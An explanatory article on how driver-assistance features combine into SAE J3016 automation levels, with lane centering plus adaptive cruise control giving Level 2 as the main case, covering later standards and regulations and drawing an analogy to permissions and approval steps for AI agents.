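# How driver-assistance features combine into a higher automation level, and whether AI agent permissions combine the same way

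## Driving features, automation levels and AI agent permissions

Driving automation means that a vehicle's hardware and software do part or all of the work of driving, and keep doing it for more than a moment. Engineers, lawmakers and journalists commonly describe it with a scale of six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), which the engineering association SAE International publishes as J3016. Adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed, and lane centering, which manages its steering, are each Level 1 features. A car using both at once is at Level 2, although each feature does only what it does alone.

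AI agents raise a similar question. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, and whoever sets it up gives it permissions, such as writing files or sending email. If two Level 1 features make a Level 2 car, two permissions that each look modest might also combine into something greater than either. "Greater" could mean that the agent can do more, that information can travel further, or that less is left for a human to do.

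### What the two features do

Adaptive cruise control manages a car's speed while the driver steers. The driver sets a speed and a following distance, and a radar or camera measures the gap to the car ahead. When the gap shrinks, the system eases off the accelerator or applies the brakes, and when the lane clears, it returns to the set speed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, April 2021) classes this as longitudinal control, meaning sustained acceleration and braking.

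Lane centering controls the car's side-to-side position, which is called lateral control. A camera finds the lane markings, software works out where the car sits between them, and small corrections keep it near the middle. The corrections usually go through the steering, but SAE International also allows for differential braking, which turns the car slightly by slowing the wheels on one side more than the other. A driver who uses lane centering alone still works the accelerator and brake.

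Steering and speed are only two parts of driving. J3016's name for the whole of the real-time work is the dynamic driving task (DDT), and it has six listed subtasks:

1. Lateral control, through steering.
2. Longitudinal control, through acceleration and braking.
3. Monitoring the surroundings: detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response.
4. Carrying out that response.
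5. Planning manoeuvres, such as a lane change.
6. Making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

The third and fourth subtasks together make up object and event detection and response (OEDR), which means noticing what happens on the road and responding to it. The list of subtasks is open-ended, since SAE International introduces it with the words "without limitation". However, the DDT excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a car that also chose its destination would not qualify for a higher level by doing so.

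Adaptive cruise control must detect the vehicle ahead to hold a gap, and lane centering must detect the lane lines. SAE International therefore counts limited OEDR, tied to the one direction of motion that each feature controls, as part of Level 1 for both features. The driver does the rest, such as spotting a child about to step off the kerb or a mattress in the road. This is why J3016 describes the driver as "completing" OEDR at the lower levels, rather than doing all of it.

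### The six levels

The levels differ in how they divide the DDT between a human and the driving automation system. The table below uses the level names from the 2021 edition.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who completes OEDR | Who provides fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver |
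| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System |

Fallback is the response when something goes wrong with the system or when the car is about to leave the feature's operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as "dense traffic on a fully access-controlled freeway". The response can be to keep driving by other means or to bring the car to a stable stop. If adaptive cruise control fails at Level 1, the driver takes over all of the driving.

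At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. The system alerts them and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system can reach a safe stop without help. Levels 4 and 5 have identical rows in the table but differ in their operational design domain. A Level 4 feature works only under stated conditions, such as inside a mapped city centre, whereas a Level 5 feature works wherever a human could drive.

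The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International groups Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving". *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), SAE International's one-page chart for the public, warns users of driver support features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The chart gives lane centering or adaptive cruise control as its example of Level 1 and both "at the same time" as its example of Level 2, a step that changes only one column in the table.

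The levels are also mutually exclusive, with no official half-steps between them. Each level is defined by the minimum a system must do, so a Level 2 feature can have extra functions and still be Level 2.

### Who writes J3016, and which edition is current

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the tenth anniversary, describes J3016's early use as a common vocabulary for a technical field. People gradually came to recognize the human roles in driving automation.

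The April 2021 edition replaced one from June 2018. SAE International wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, through a joint working group formed in 2018. ISO's version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is numbered ISO/SAE PAS 22736 and differs from the SAE text only in name, number and minor editorial points. The main revisions concerned the higher levels. SAE International's announcement, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first, followed by new terms for the remote support of vehicles.

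A newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, is in force as of December 2026. For Levels 1 and 2, the visible change is in the short descriptions at the start of the document. Level 1 is now described as driver support for "steering OR speed" instead of "Driver Assistance", and Level 2 as driver support for "steering AND speed" instead of "Partial Driving Automation". Both new descriptions add that the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed.

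The new labels are clearer. The words "assistance" and "partial" did not convey that the difference was one direction of control versus two, and "partial automation" could leave a driver unsure which part was still theirs. SAE International cautions that the new descriptions are not the definitions, which are in the fourth and fifth sections of the document. Going by the descriptions, though, the border between Levels 1 and 2 has not moved since 2021. The new edition also keeps two principles from the old one: the features engaged at a given moment determine the level, and the levels refer to the roles the design intends.

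ISO is revising its own text. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists August 2023 as the revision's start date.

J3016 is voluntary for carmakers. SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". In the 2026 edition, SAE adds that the document is not a safety standard.

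### Levels describe the design, not the performance

An automation level specifies what the person and the system are each supposed to do. In the 2021 edition, SAE International defines a "role" as what a person or system is expected to do given the design, regardless of what they actually do on the road. It gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is engaged. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it.

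The roles depend on the system's design and the instructions the user receives, and neither a malfunction nor a user's mistake changes them. SAE International cites section 8.2 of J3016 for this, and also for the point that the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". Nobody can establish a feature's level just by watching the car. The manufacturer decides what the feature must do, under which conditions it works and what level it has.

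A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car might drive identically for an hour on the same motorway, each steering and controlling its own speed without input from the person in the driver's seat. They differ in what their designers expect of that person. The Level 2 driver must watch the road and deal with whatever the system misses, while the person in the Level 3 car only has to be ready to respond to an alert.

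A level therefore describes which driving tasks belong to the driver and which to the system, not how well the system performs them. A Level 2 system that goes a month without needing help is still a Level 2 system, and so is one that often drifts towards the lane markings, though it is a poor one. Defining levels this way lets drivers know before setting off which tasks are theirs, and clarifying the driver's role is the first purpose that SAE International lists for the standard. However, a buyer cannot learn from the level how well the system drives, or whether real drivers do the tasks left to them.

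### Agents, tools, permissions and approval steps

The model at the centre of an AI agent is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own, so it needs tools, which are functions that ordinary software carries out. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the tool and giving details such as which file to open. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The agent repeats this loop, anywhere from a few times to a few thousand times, until the model gives the user an answer instead of writing another request.

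A permission is authority for an agent to use a tool or resource. The program that runs the agent, the operating system, or the mail service can enforce it. For example, if the agent requests a file outside the folder it may use, the request fails. Permissions can be broad, such as reading every file on a computer, or narrow, such as reading the files in a single folder without changing them. Having a permission does not make an agent good at using it, just as having an automation level does not make a car good at staying in its lane.

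An approval step is a point at which the agent must wait for a human to accept an action. It differs from a permission. An agent with permission to send email may still have to wait for its user to click "accept" before each message goes out. Without that permission, the agent could not send email, so there would be no send action for the user to accept.

An example agent has two permissions. It can read and write files in one project folder, and it can send email from its user's account. Its user, who manages the renovation of a small office building, types one instruction at the end of the month: write the progress report from the files in the folder and email it to the client.

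The agent first lists the files in the folder and finds a budget spreadsheet, the contractors' timesheets and some meeting notes. It reads all of them, then writes a two-page report and saves it in the folder as a new file. When it rereads the report, it notices that the spending total leaves out the last invoice, and it corrects the figure. It finds the client's address in the meeting notes, puts the report into a message and sends it. Finally, it tells the user that the job is done.

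The agent needed both permissions to finish the job. If it had been able to use only the folder, the user would have had to email the report. An agent with only email access could have written to the client only about what the user had typed into the instruction. The two permissions resemble speed control and steering in that each covers a part of the work that the other does not.

How much the user still has to do also depends on whether the agent needs approval before sending, even though its two permissions are the same either way. If it needs approval, the user sees the finished message, can check the total and the address, and decides whether to send it. Otherwise, the user may have nothing more to do after giving the instruction, and the client may read the report before the user does.

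## The rule that turns two Level 1 features into Level 2

The body of J3016 implies the rule in its definitions of the two levels. In the 2021 edition, SAE International defines Level 1 as the sustained execution of either lateral or longitudinal control, "but not both simultaneously", and Level 2 as the sustained execution of both. At either level, the driver completes object and event detection and response (OEDR).

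Without the words in brackets, a car that steers and controls its own speed would fit the definitions of both Level 1 and Level 2, because a system that does both tasks also does one. The bracketed words exclude such a car from Level 1, which leaves Level 2 as the only level at which the system controls the car's motion while the driver completes OEDR. Because the definition includes the word "simultaneously", someone who uses lane centering on the way to work and adaptive cruise control on the way home has driven at Level 1 both times, not at Level 2.

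Each feature alone controls either lateral or longitudinal motion, so each is Level 1. When the driver engages both features, the car controls lateral and longitudinal motion at once, which rules out Level 1 and meets the definition of Level 2. The car does not reach Level 3 because the driver still has to watch for everything the two features miss.

Two systems that each do one thing can together count as the single "driving automation system" in the Level 2 definition, because SAE International defines such a system by what its hardware and software can do "collectively". That definition doesn't require a single supplier, computer or button.

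### The carmakers' statement of the rule

*Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) states that a driving automation system with Level 1 lane centering and Level 1 adaptive cruise control "delivers Level 2 capability when both Level 1 features are engaged simultaneously". Ford led the project through the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), a joint research body, with General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen taking part. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sponsored it.

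They add that the levels apply regardless of which system, feature or application "is said to be delivering the function", so a carmaker could not keep the pair at Level 1 by selling the two features under separate names.

The CAMP report is good evidence of what J3016 means, although CAMP is not SAE International and the report interprets the standard's first edition rather than the current one. In the September 2016 revision, SAE International credits CAMP's project as one source of the lessons behind the changes. The two groups also seem to have shared at least one member. The CAMP report lists B. Wendling as an author, and *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, published by SAE International, is an interview with Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee at the time of the 2021 edition.

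Tellis and colleagues say it helps to know which systems can become Level 2 when a driver uses them together, because Level 2 systems may raise human-factors problems of their own. The distinction between Levels 0 and 1 is useful here because a Level 1 feature, unlike a Level 0 function, can be half of a Level 2 combination.

### The rule stated formally

Let F be the set of features engaged at a given moment. For each feature f in F, let m(f) be the set of motion-control subtasks that f performs on a sustained basis. There are only two such subtasks, so m(f) can contain "lateral", "longitudinal", both or neither. Let M be the union of all these sets, meaning every subtask that at least one engaged feature performs. As long as the driver completes OEDR:

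- if M is empty, the car is at Level 0;
- if M contains one subtask, the car is at Level 1;
- if M contains both subtasks, the car is at Level 2.

For adaptive cruise control, m(f) = {longitudinal}, and for lane centering, m(f) = {lateral}. The union of these sets contains both subtasks, so the car is at Level 2.

This matches the series of yes-or-no questions that Tellis and colleagues use to classify a single feature. A feature that performs neither sustained lateral nor sustained longitudinal control in place of the driver is Level 0. A feature that performs only one of them is Level 1. A feature that performs both is Level 2 if the driver must supervise it in normal operation. Taking the union lets the same questions apply to several features at once.

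Because M is a union, the order in which the driver switches the features on makes no difference. Engaging another feature can add a subtask to M but never remove one. A second feature, however sophisticated, does not change M if the subtask it performs is already there.

### Why the union does not reach Level 3

Each of the two features detects something, but even together they fall far short of the complete OEDR that Level 3 needs. Tellis and colleagues note that adaptive cruise control leaves the driver to handle large potholes and vehicles that cut in closely, and to judge whether the set speed suits the road and the weather, and lane centering doesn't help with any of these tasks.

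Combining two partial detection functions therefore produces a larger one that is still partial. Tellis and colleagues do not count a system that performs part of OEDR as higher automation unless it performs the complete DDT. SAE International applies the same all-or-nothing rule to fallback, so a Level 3 feature that can bring the car to a safe stop in only some circumstances is still Level 3.

Engaging more driver support features would not add up to Level 3, even if together they detected every relevant object and event. The features would also have to make every appropriate response. SAE International notes that Level 3 and 4 features, unlike Level 1 and 2 features, monitor the limits of their own operational design domain and prevent operation outside it. The makers of a Level 3 feature also have to design it for someone who is not watching the road. Driver support features are designed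 for someone who is, and adding more of them does not change that.

### Hard cases

Most of the difficult cases depend on the word "sustained". SAE International defines sustained operation as performing part or all of the DDT "both between and across external events". An external event is a situation that needs a response, such as another vehicle, a lane marking or a traffic sign. A sustained feature must therefore keep working between these events as well as respond to them.

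The table applies the rule to several combinations. In each case the driver completes OEDR.

| In use together | Sustained lateral control | Sustained longitudinal control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control and lane centering | Lane centering | Adaptive cruise control | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance | None | Adaptive cruise control | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking | None | Adaptive cruise control | 1 |
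| Lane centering and automatic emergency braking | Lane centering | None | 1 |
| Conventional cruise control and lane centering | Lane centering | None | 1 |
| Conventional cruise control and lane keeping assistance | None | None | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control and a second feature that slows the car for bends | None | Both features | 1 |

**Lane keeping assistance** has a similar name to lane centering, but it acts only when the car is about to leave its lane. The driver is steering the whole time, so SAE International excludes it from driving automation. Toyota's Automated Highway Driving Assistant shows the difference. According to a 2013 press description quoted by Tellis and colleagues, earlier lane systems gave a warning or a little steering feedback when the car began to stray. The new system's Lane Trace Control adjusts the steering to hold a line within the lane. Toyota paired it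 with a form of adaptive cruise control, and Tellis and colleagues class the result as Level 2. If Toyota had used the earlier lane system instead, the pair would have been Level 1.

Automatic emergency braking can brake harder than adaptive cruise control does, but it only responds to events and does not manage the car's speed between emergencies. SAE International's 2021 chart for the public gives it as an example of a Level 0 feature, alongside blind spot and lane departure warnings. A car that combines it with lane centering is still Level 1, even though the car steers itself and can brake itself, because the driver controls the speed for the rest of the journey.

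Conventional cruise control fails the definition for the opposite reason. It holds a set speed for as long as the driver likes but does not respond to the car in front. Tellis and colleagues accept that it performs "sustained closed-loop control of vehicle speed", meaning that it continually measures and corrects the speed, but they exclude it because it reacts to nothing outside the car. SAE International also places it at Level 0 in J3016. "Sustained" therefore has a narrower technical meaning here than in everyday use.

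The least intuitive row pairs conventional cruise control with lane centering. J3016 has no worked example of this pair, but Level 1 follows from its definitions. On an empty motorway, the car would behave exactly like one at Level 2, and its driver would neither steer nor press a pedal. If there is a slower lorry ahead, the Level 2 car's adaptive cruise control slows down for it, while conventional cruise control keeps going until the driver brakes. Since a driver using conventional cruise control has to manage the car's speed in traffic, it makes sense to say that longitudinal control is still the driver's job. The drawback is that two drivers can be doing the same thing with their hands and feet while their cars are at different levels.

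Combining two features on the same axis does not raise the automation level. A feature can also improve greatly on its own axis without changing level. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, for example, vehicles send each other their speeds by radio so that the car can follow more smoothly. Tellis and colleagues class it as Level 1, the same as ordinary adaptive cruise control.

The rule also applies to low-speed manoeuvres. SAE International classes a parking feature as Level 1 if it steers the car into a space while the driver works the pedals, and as Level 2 if it also controls the car's speed while the driver supervises.

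### Why this is not addition

*Active Driving Assistance*, from the driver-education website My Car Does What, describes lane centering with adaptive cruise control as "one plus one equals Level 2 automation". Adding the levels gives the right answer for this pair but fails as a general method. Two Level 1 features that both control speed leave the car at Level 1, and no number of Level 1 features makes a Level 3 car.

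In section 8.3 of J3016, SAE International describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which rules out adding them. Nominal numbers are labels, like bus route numbers, so adding them is meaningless. Even ordinal numbers, which give a rank such as a runner's finishing place, cannot sensibly be added.

The steps between the levels also differ in kind. The step to Level 2 gives the system a second motion-control subtask, for example, while the step to Level 5 only removes the limits on its operational design domain. Because the steps don't add a common unit of automation, adding level numbers together is meaningless.

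"Nominal" is arguably too strong a word, though, because the levels do have an order. The system does a larger share of the work at each successive level, and Tellis and colleagues note that the higher levels include the capabilities of the lower ones. SAE International specifically denies that the numbers rank features by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. A Level 2 feature for fast motorways could be harder to build than a Level 4 shuttle on a fenced track. The levels can therefore be ordered by which tasks the system performs without being quantities, and the union needs only that order.

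The same section rules out fractional levels. Adaptive cruise control with lane keeping assistance is not Level 1.5, even though it helps the driver more than adaptive cruise control alone. SAE International's reason is that fractional levels would blur the division of work between the driver and the system; for example, a driver could not tell from "Level 1.5" whether to steer.

### One feature or two

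Section 8.4 of J3016 seems to conflict with the rule. SAE International states there that a feature cannot have more than one level, and that in a car whose system offers several features at different levels, the features engage for the user "sequentially, rather than simultaneously". If features only engage one after another, then the combination of lane centering and adaptive cruise control would have to be something other than two features engaged together.

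On the one-feature reading, the combination is a new Level 2 feature. SAE International defines a feature as a system's functionality "at a given level of driving automation" within a particular operational design domain, so a change of level means a different feature. When a driver using adaptive cruise control switches on lane centering, the Level 1 feature ends and a Level 2 feature begins, even if the same radar and software still control the speed. J3016 gives examples of such features, including a Level 2 highway feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a steady distance from the vehicle ahead.

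On the two-feature reading, the driver has engaged two Level 1 features and the car is at Level 2. Neither feature has changed level, because Level 2 describes what they do together. Several passages in J3016 fit this reading better. J3016 attaches the level exhibited at any moment to the "feature(s)" engaged, which allows for more than one. It describes a driver as operating a vehicle with support from "one or more" Level 1 or 2 features. One of its example vehicles has Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 1 lane centering and a Level 3 traffic jam feature, but no separate Level 2 feature.

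The "sequentially" passage is weaker evidence for the one-feature reading than it appears. The car in that example has four features that all control its speed: Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Highway assistance already does what adaptive cruise control does, so engaging both would be pointless. Lane centering and adaptive cruise control do not overlap in this way, and SAE International does not mention such a pair in the passage. It also describes how features engage "from the standpoint of the user", which is not a general ban on two features working at once.

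The names used in showrooms and owner's manuals don't settle whether the pair is one feature or two. AAA and Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), a list of common names for driver-assistance features, gives the pair its own entry, "Active Driving Assistance", which suggests one feature, but defines it as the "simultaneous use" of two features that are also listed separately.

### The 2013 and 2014 wordings

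Earlier documents described combinations more explicitly. In May 2013, before J3016 existed, NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* defined its own scale, from Level 0 to Level 4. A Level 1 vehicle could have several automated functions if they "operate independently from each other". Level 2 required at least two primary control functions "designed to work in unison", and the policy's example was adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering.

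NHTSA also offered a physical test. At Level 2, the driver could have hands off the steering wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time, which no combination of systems working in unison allowed at Level 1.

The two criteria usually agree, but they can conflict. A car might have adaptive cruise control from one supplier and lane centering from another, each with its own button and no communication between them. The functions operate independently, which suggests Level 1, but a driver who engages both can take hands and feet off the controls at the same time, which suggests Level 2. NHTSA's text has no rule for which criterion takes precedence. Under the union rule, the car is at Level 2 whether or not the features were designed to work together.

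NHTSA's version captured coordination between functions, which the union leaves out. Functions designed to work in unison can share information, while two separate features might not. For example, the car can slow down when a bend is too tight for the steering system to follow at the current speed. But this coordination affects how well the car drives, which J3016's levels do not measure.

NHTSA's 2013 scale also counted conventional cruise control, automatic braking, lane keeping and electronic stability control as Level 1, although J3016 excludes all of them from driving automation. With so many functions at Level 1, NHTSA needed another condition to keep ordinary combinations of them from reaching Level 2. J3016 can simply combine the functions that remain after it excludes those that are not sustained.

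The first edition of J3016 followed in January 2014. In its summary of that edition, SAE International's *Automated Driving* defines "system" to include a "combination of driver assistance systems". It describes Level 2 as "one or more driver assistance systems" controlling both steering and speed. This wording covers one system that steers and another that controls speed, and it doesn't require them to work in unison.

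The September 2016 revision of J3016 replaced "one or more driver assistance systems" with "a driving automation system" and added "but not both simultaneously" to Level 1. The revision notes suggest that separate features could still combine into Level 2, despite the change from plural to singular. SAE International wrote there that it had clarified what distinguishes Levels 0 to 2 while preserving the "functional distinctions" of the 2014 edition. If a combination of systems counted as Level 2 in 2014 and the distinctions stayed the same, it still counted in 2016. The CAMP report from March 2016 supports this conclusion with its explicit statement about two Level 1 features.

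The two-feature reading therefore fits better when the car has two separate features, and the one-feature reading fits a car whose maker designed and sells the combination as a single product. J3016 allows for both kinds of car. The formal rule gives Level 2 whether F contains two features with one subtask each or a single feature with both.

### What depends on the answer

Both readings give the same level, but they differ on who is responsible for deciding it. A manufacturer assigns each feature its level and its operational design domain. If the pair is one Level 2 feature, the manufacturer must have specified it as such, with instructions for using the combination. If the pair is two Level 1 features, a driver can bring about Level 2 by pressing a second button, and the combination may not have been designed as a whole by anyone. Tellis and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of Level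 2 features may want to add countermeasures against complacency, a driver's tendency to trust a system too much and stop watching it. A manufacturer that considers each Level 1 feature only separately could miss the need for them.

The readings also differ on where the combination works. Suppose adaptive cruise control works at any speed, but lane centering needs clear lane markings and a speed above 60 km/h. As separate features, they give Level 2 only where both work, on well-marked roads above 60 km/h. The maker of a single Level 2 feature could restrict it to narrower conditions, such as motorways, and leave each Level 1 feature available elsewhere.

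The difference is clearest when a feature fails. SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 steering feature that loses one of its cameras, can no longer detect lane markings reliably and switches itself off. The driver must immediately resume steering. If adaptive cruise control is a separate feature, it can stay engaged, and the car drops from Level 2 to Level 1. If a single feature controls both steering and speed, the maker has to decide in advance whether speed control should continue or the driver should take over both at once.

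## Installed, available or engaged: which features are counted

A car that drops to Level 1 when a camera fails still has lane centering installed. Whether to call it a Level 2 car depends on which features one counts: those installed, those the driver could engage together, or those engaged now. The rule for combining features can be applied to any of these sets, but the resulting levels often differ.

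SAE International counts the engaged features. A driver who leaves both features off all day has driven at Level 0, even if the car could have done more. Similarly, an agent may never use a permission it has. Tellis and colleagues instead apply the levels to all the functions that a driver "can engage simultaneously", so the level describes what the system can offer. They also describe what the driver is getting from it at the moment, as an "operating state" that changes when the driver switches functions on and off.

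Tellis and colleagues add that the levels do not apply to whole vehicles, since many cars with driving automation often run at Level 0. "A Level 2 car" is therefore shorthand for either a car whose features can reach Level 2 or one whose features are operating at Level 2 now.

The installed features can also add up to a level that the car never reaches. Suppose a car has a traffic-jam version of adaptive cruise control that works only below 40 km/h, and lane centering that works only above 60 km/h. Together the two features control speed and steering, so counting what is installed gives Level 2. But they can never work at the same time, so the driver never gets more than Level 1.

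### One drive under three tests

The table describes a 45-minute commute in a car with separate buttons for adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Adaptive cruise control works at any speed. Lane centering needs clear lane markings and a speed above 60 km/h, and it can run with or without adaptive cruise control. The last three columns give the automation level that results from counting the features that are installed, available or engaged.

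| Time | What happens | Installed | Could engage together here | Engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The driver sets off through side streets with both features off | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8:04 | On a main road at 50 km/h, the driver switches on adaptive cruise control | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8:09 | The car joins a motorway and speeds up to 100 km/h | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8:10 | The driver switches on lane centering | 2 | 2 | 2 |
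| 8:21 | Roadworks hide the lane markings, and lane centering stops steering | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8:25 | The markings return, and lane centering resumes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8:32 | The driver brakes for a merging lorry, which cancels adaptive cruise control | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8:33 | The driver switches adaptive cruise control back on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8:40 | The driver switches off both features and leaves the motorway for a 50 km/h road | 2 | 1 | 0 |

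Counting only engaged features, the car has spent 25 minutes at Level 2, 11 at Level 1 and 9 at Level 0 by the time the driver parks at 8:45. Counting installed features instead puts it at Level 2 for all 45 minutes, including the time in the side streets when the driver was doing everything.

The values in the middle column depend on what "can" means. In the table it means "can on this stretch of road". Tellis and colleagues apply the levels independently of the operational design domain, which suggests they mean "can somewhere, by design". The middle column would then be 2 throughout, the same as the installed column, though the two would still differ for the car with the traffic-jam feature.

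Only the engaged column tracks the driver's tasks, but a Level 1 entry doesn't show whether the driver has to steer or control the speed. The driver has to take over the steering at 8:21 and the speed at 8:32, and both entries are Level 1.

A feature can also be switched on without being engaged. Many countries apply the vehicle regulations of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a system that is on is either active, meaning it is assisting the driver, or in stand-by. A system in stand-by is "passive" if it could become active straight away and "inactive" if something prevents that, such as being outside its limits. During the roadworks, lane centering is on but inactive.

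Only a feature in active mode is performing its part of driving in J3016's sense. UNECE likewise bases the level on what is being controlled at the time, so a system that normally controls both steering and speed drops from level 2 to level 1 while it controls only one of them.

### What the controls allow

The commuter could use neither feature, either one alone, or both. Other designs allow fewer combinations. If lane centering works only with adaptive cruise control, the driver can't use lane centering alone. If one button starts both features and neither is available separately, the car switches directly between Level 0 and Level 2.

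The effect of a single action depends on whether lane centering can run without adaptive cruise control. In the commuter's car it can, so braking for the lorry cancels speed control but leaves the steering support on, and the car drops to Level 1. In a car whose lane centering depends on adaptive cruise control, braking has to end both, and the driver must immediately steer as well as manage the speed. Switching on lane centering from Level 0 takes the commuter's car to Level 1, but it takes a car that starts cruise control at the same time to Level 2.

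Tesla's Autosteer appears to be a dependent feature. Centro's *Tesla Just Paywalled A Basic Feature* (2026) quotes a description in which Autosteer maintains "your speed and distance from a leading vehicle" and keeps the car in its lane. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*, Tesla has also called the package "Traffic-Aware Cruise Control with Autosteer". Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's adaptive cruise control, however, works by itself.

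Regulators can also limit the combinations. Under the UN regulation, when a driver switches off a system that provides both steering and speed control, the car must not switch automatically to another system that continuously provides either one. The driver goes from Level 2 to Level 0 and has to turn on adaptive cruise control separately. This makes the handover larger but easier to understand, because the driver doesn't have to work out whether steering or speed control is still on.

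### Tesla takes a combination apart

Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had included Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer on every car as "Basic Autopilot" for nearly seven years. In January 2026, Tesla removed Autosteer. Stumpf's *Tesla Removes Autosteer From All Model 3 And Model Y Trims* reported that the US order page for those models still included Traffic-Aware Cruise Control but not Autosteer. CBT News reported that the change also covered Canada and that buyers could get Autosteer only through the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) subscription, at $99 a month. Existing owners kept the features they had bought.

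A new Tesla without the subscription could therefore reach only Level 1, where the previous year's car could reach Level 2. Tesla had removed the feature that supplied sustained steering, so the car could no longer combine steering with speed control. The remaining feature was no worse at controlling speed than before.

The case also makes the word "installed" ambiguous. According to Electrek, buyers now had to pay for software that was once standard. If payment alone restores steering support, the car already had the parts it needed, and counting hardware would give the wrong answer. What the driver could engage depended on the subscription, so two otherwise identical cars could have different highest levels, and a car's highest level could change when its owner's payment lapsed.

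Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* calls the missing feature "lane keeping", while Electrek and Stumpf describe it as keeping the car centered. The distinction matters because only lane centering could have made the old package Level 2.

### The consumer name

AAA, Consumer Reports and four other organisations, including SAE International and the market-research company J.D. Power, chose "Active Driving Assistance" as the common name for the pair. The name means using both features at the same time, so it strictly applies only while both are engaged.

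Shoppers, however, will mostly see the name in descriptions of a car's features. My Car Does What describes Active Driving Assistance as a feature that the driver activates, and lists Cadillac Super Cruise, Ford BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as brand names. A shopper can reasonably take the name to mean that the car can do both at once, but not that it always does.

The organisations ask carmakers to adopt the common names alongside their brand names so that buyers can tell what a system does, which a name like "ProPILOT" does not make obvious.

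### Rules for approving the car

UN Regulation 171 is based on what a system can do, because regulators approve a car before it goes on sale and cannot know which features its driver will use. It covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which UNECE defines as hardware and software "collectively capable" of assisting with both steering and speed on a sustained basis. UNECE treats these systems as Level 2.

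The duties fall on manufacturers, who must show that the system meets the requirements before the car gets approval. UNECE states that it does not intend the regulation to set requirements for drivers, but many of the requirements concern how the system is used. In the original text, for example, the system must be off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver may turn it on. The manufacturer must build this behaviour into every car of the type, including cars whose owners never use the system.

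A car with a DCAS, which is a Level 2 system, must also have advanced emergency braking and a system that either warns the driver or intervenes when the car leaves its lane. These additional features do not raise the automation level.

Regulation 171 covers only some Level 2 combinations. UNECE excludes automatic steering functions approved under the older Regulation 79, "even when a system is exercising longitudinal control at the same time", unless the manufacturer declares them to be part of a DCAS. Two cars could therefore both be steering and controlling their speed at Level 2 while different regulations cover their steering. Which regulation applies depends on the manufacturer's declaration, regardless of the features engaged on the road.

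The regulation came into force on 22 September 2024. A first series of amendments has applied since 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2025). UNECE's members adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Such amendments enter into force unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025), so the second series could take effect around the end of 2026 at the earliest.

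The second series would let a system start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) describes two versions, one hands-off on motorways and the other hands-on on all types of road. According to a meeting record carried by GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative worried that this could bring DCAS too close to automated driving. The systems would still be Level 2 as long as the driver had to supervise them, but Norway's concern is reasonable because a driver with less to do may find it harder to remember that they must still supervise.

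China's mandatory standard for the same kind of system, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "combined driving assistance", and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list on the website NewlyPossible, identifies the standard as Level 2. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 had combined driving assistance.

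The Chinese standard separates basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering would presumably belong in the single-lane group. J3016 has no such subdivisions, and a car that gained supervised lane changing would stay at Level 2. Chinese regulators evidently want different safety requirements for systems that J3016 puts at the same level.

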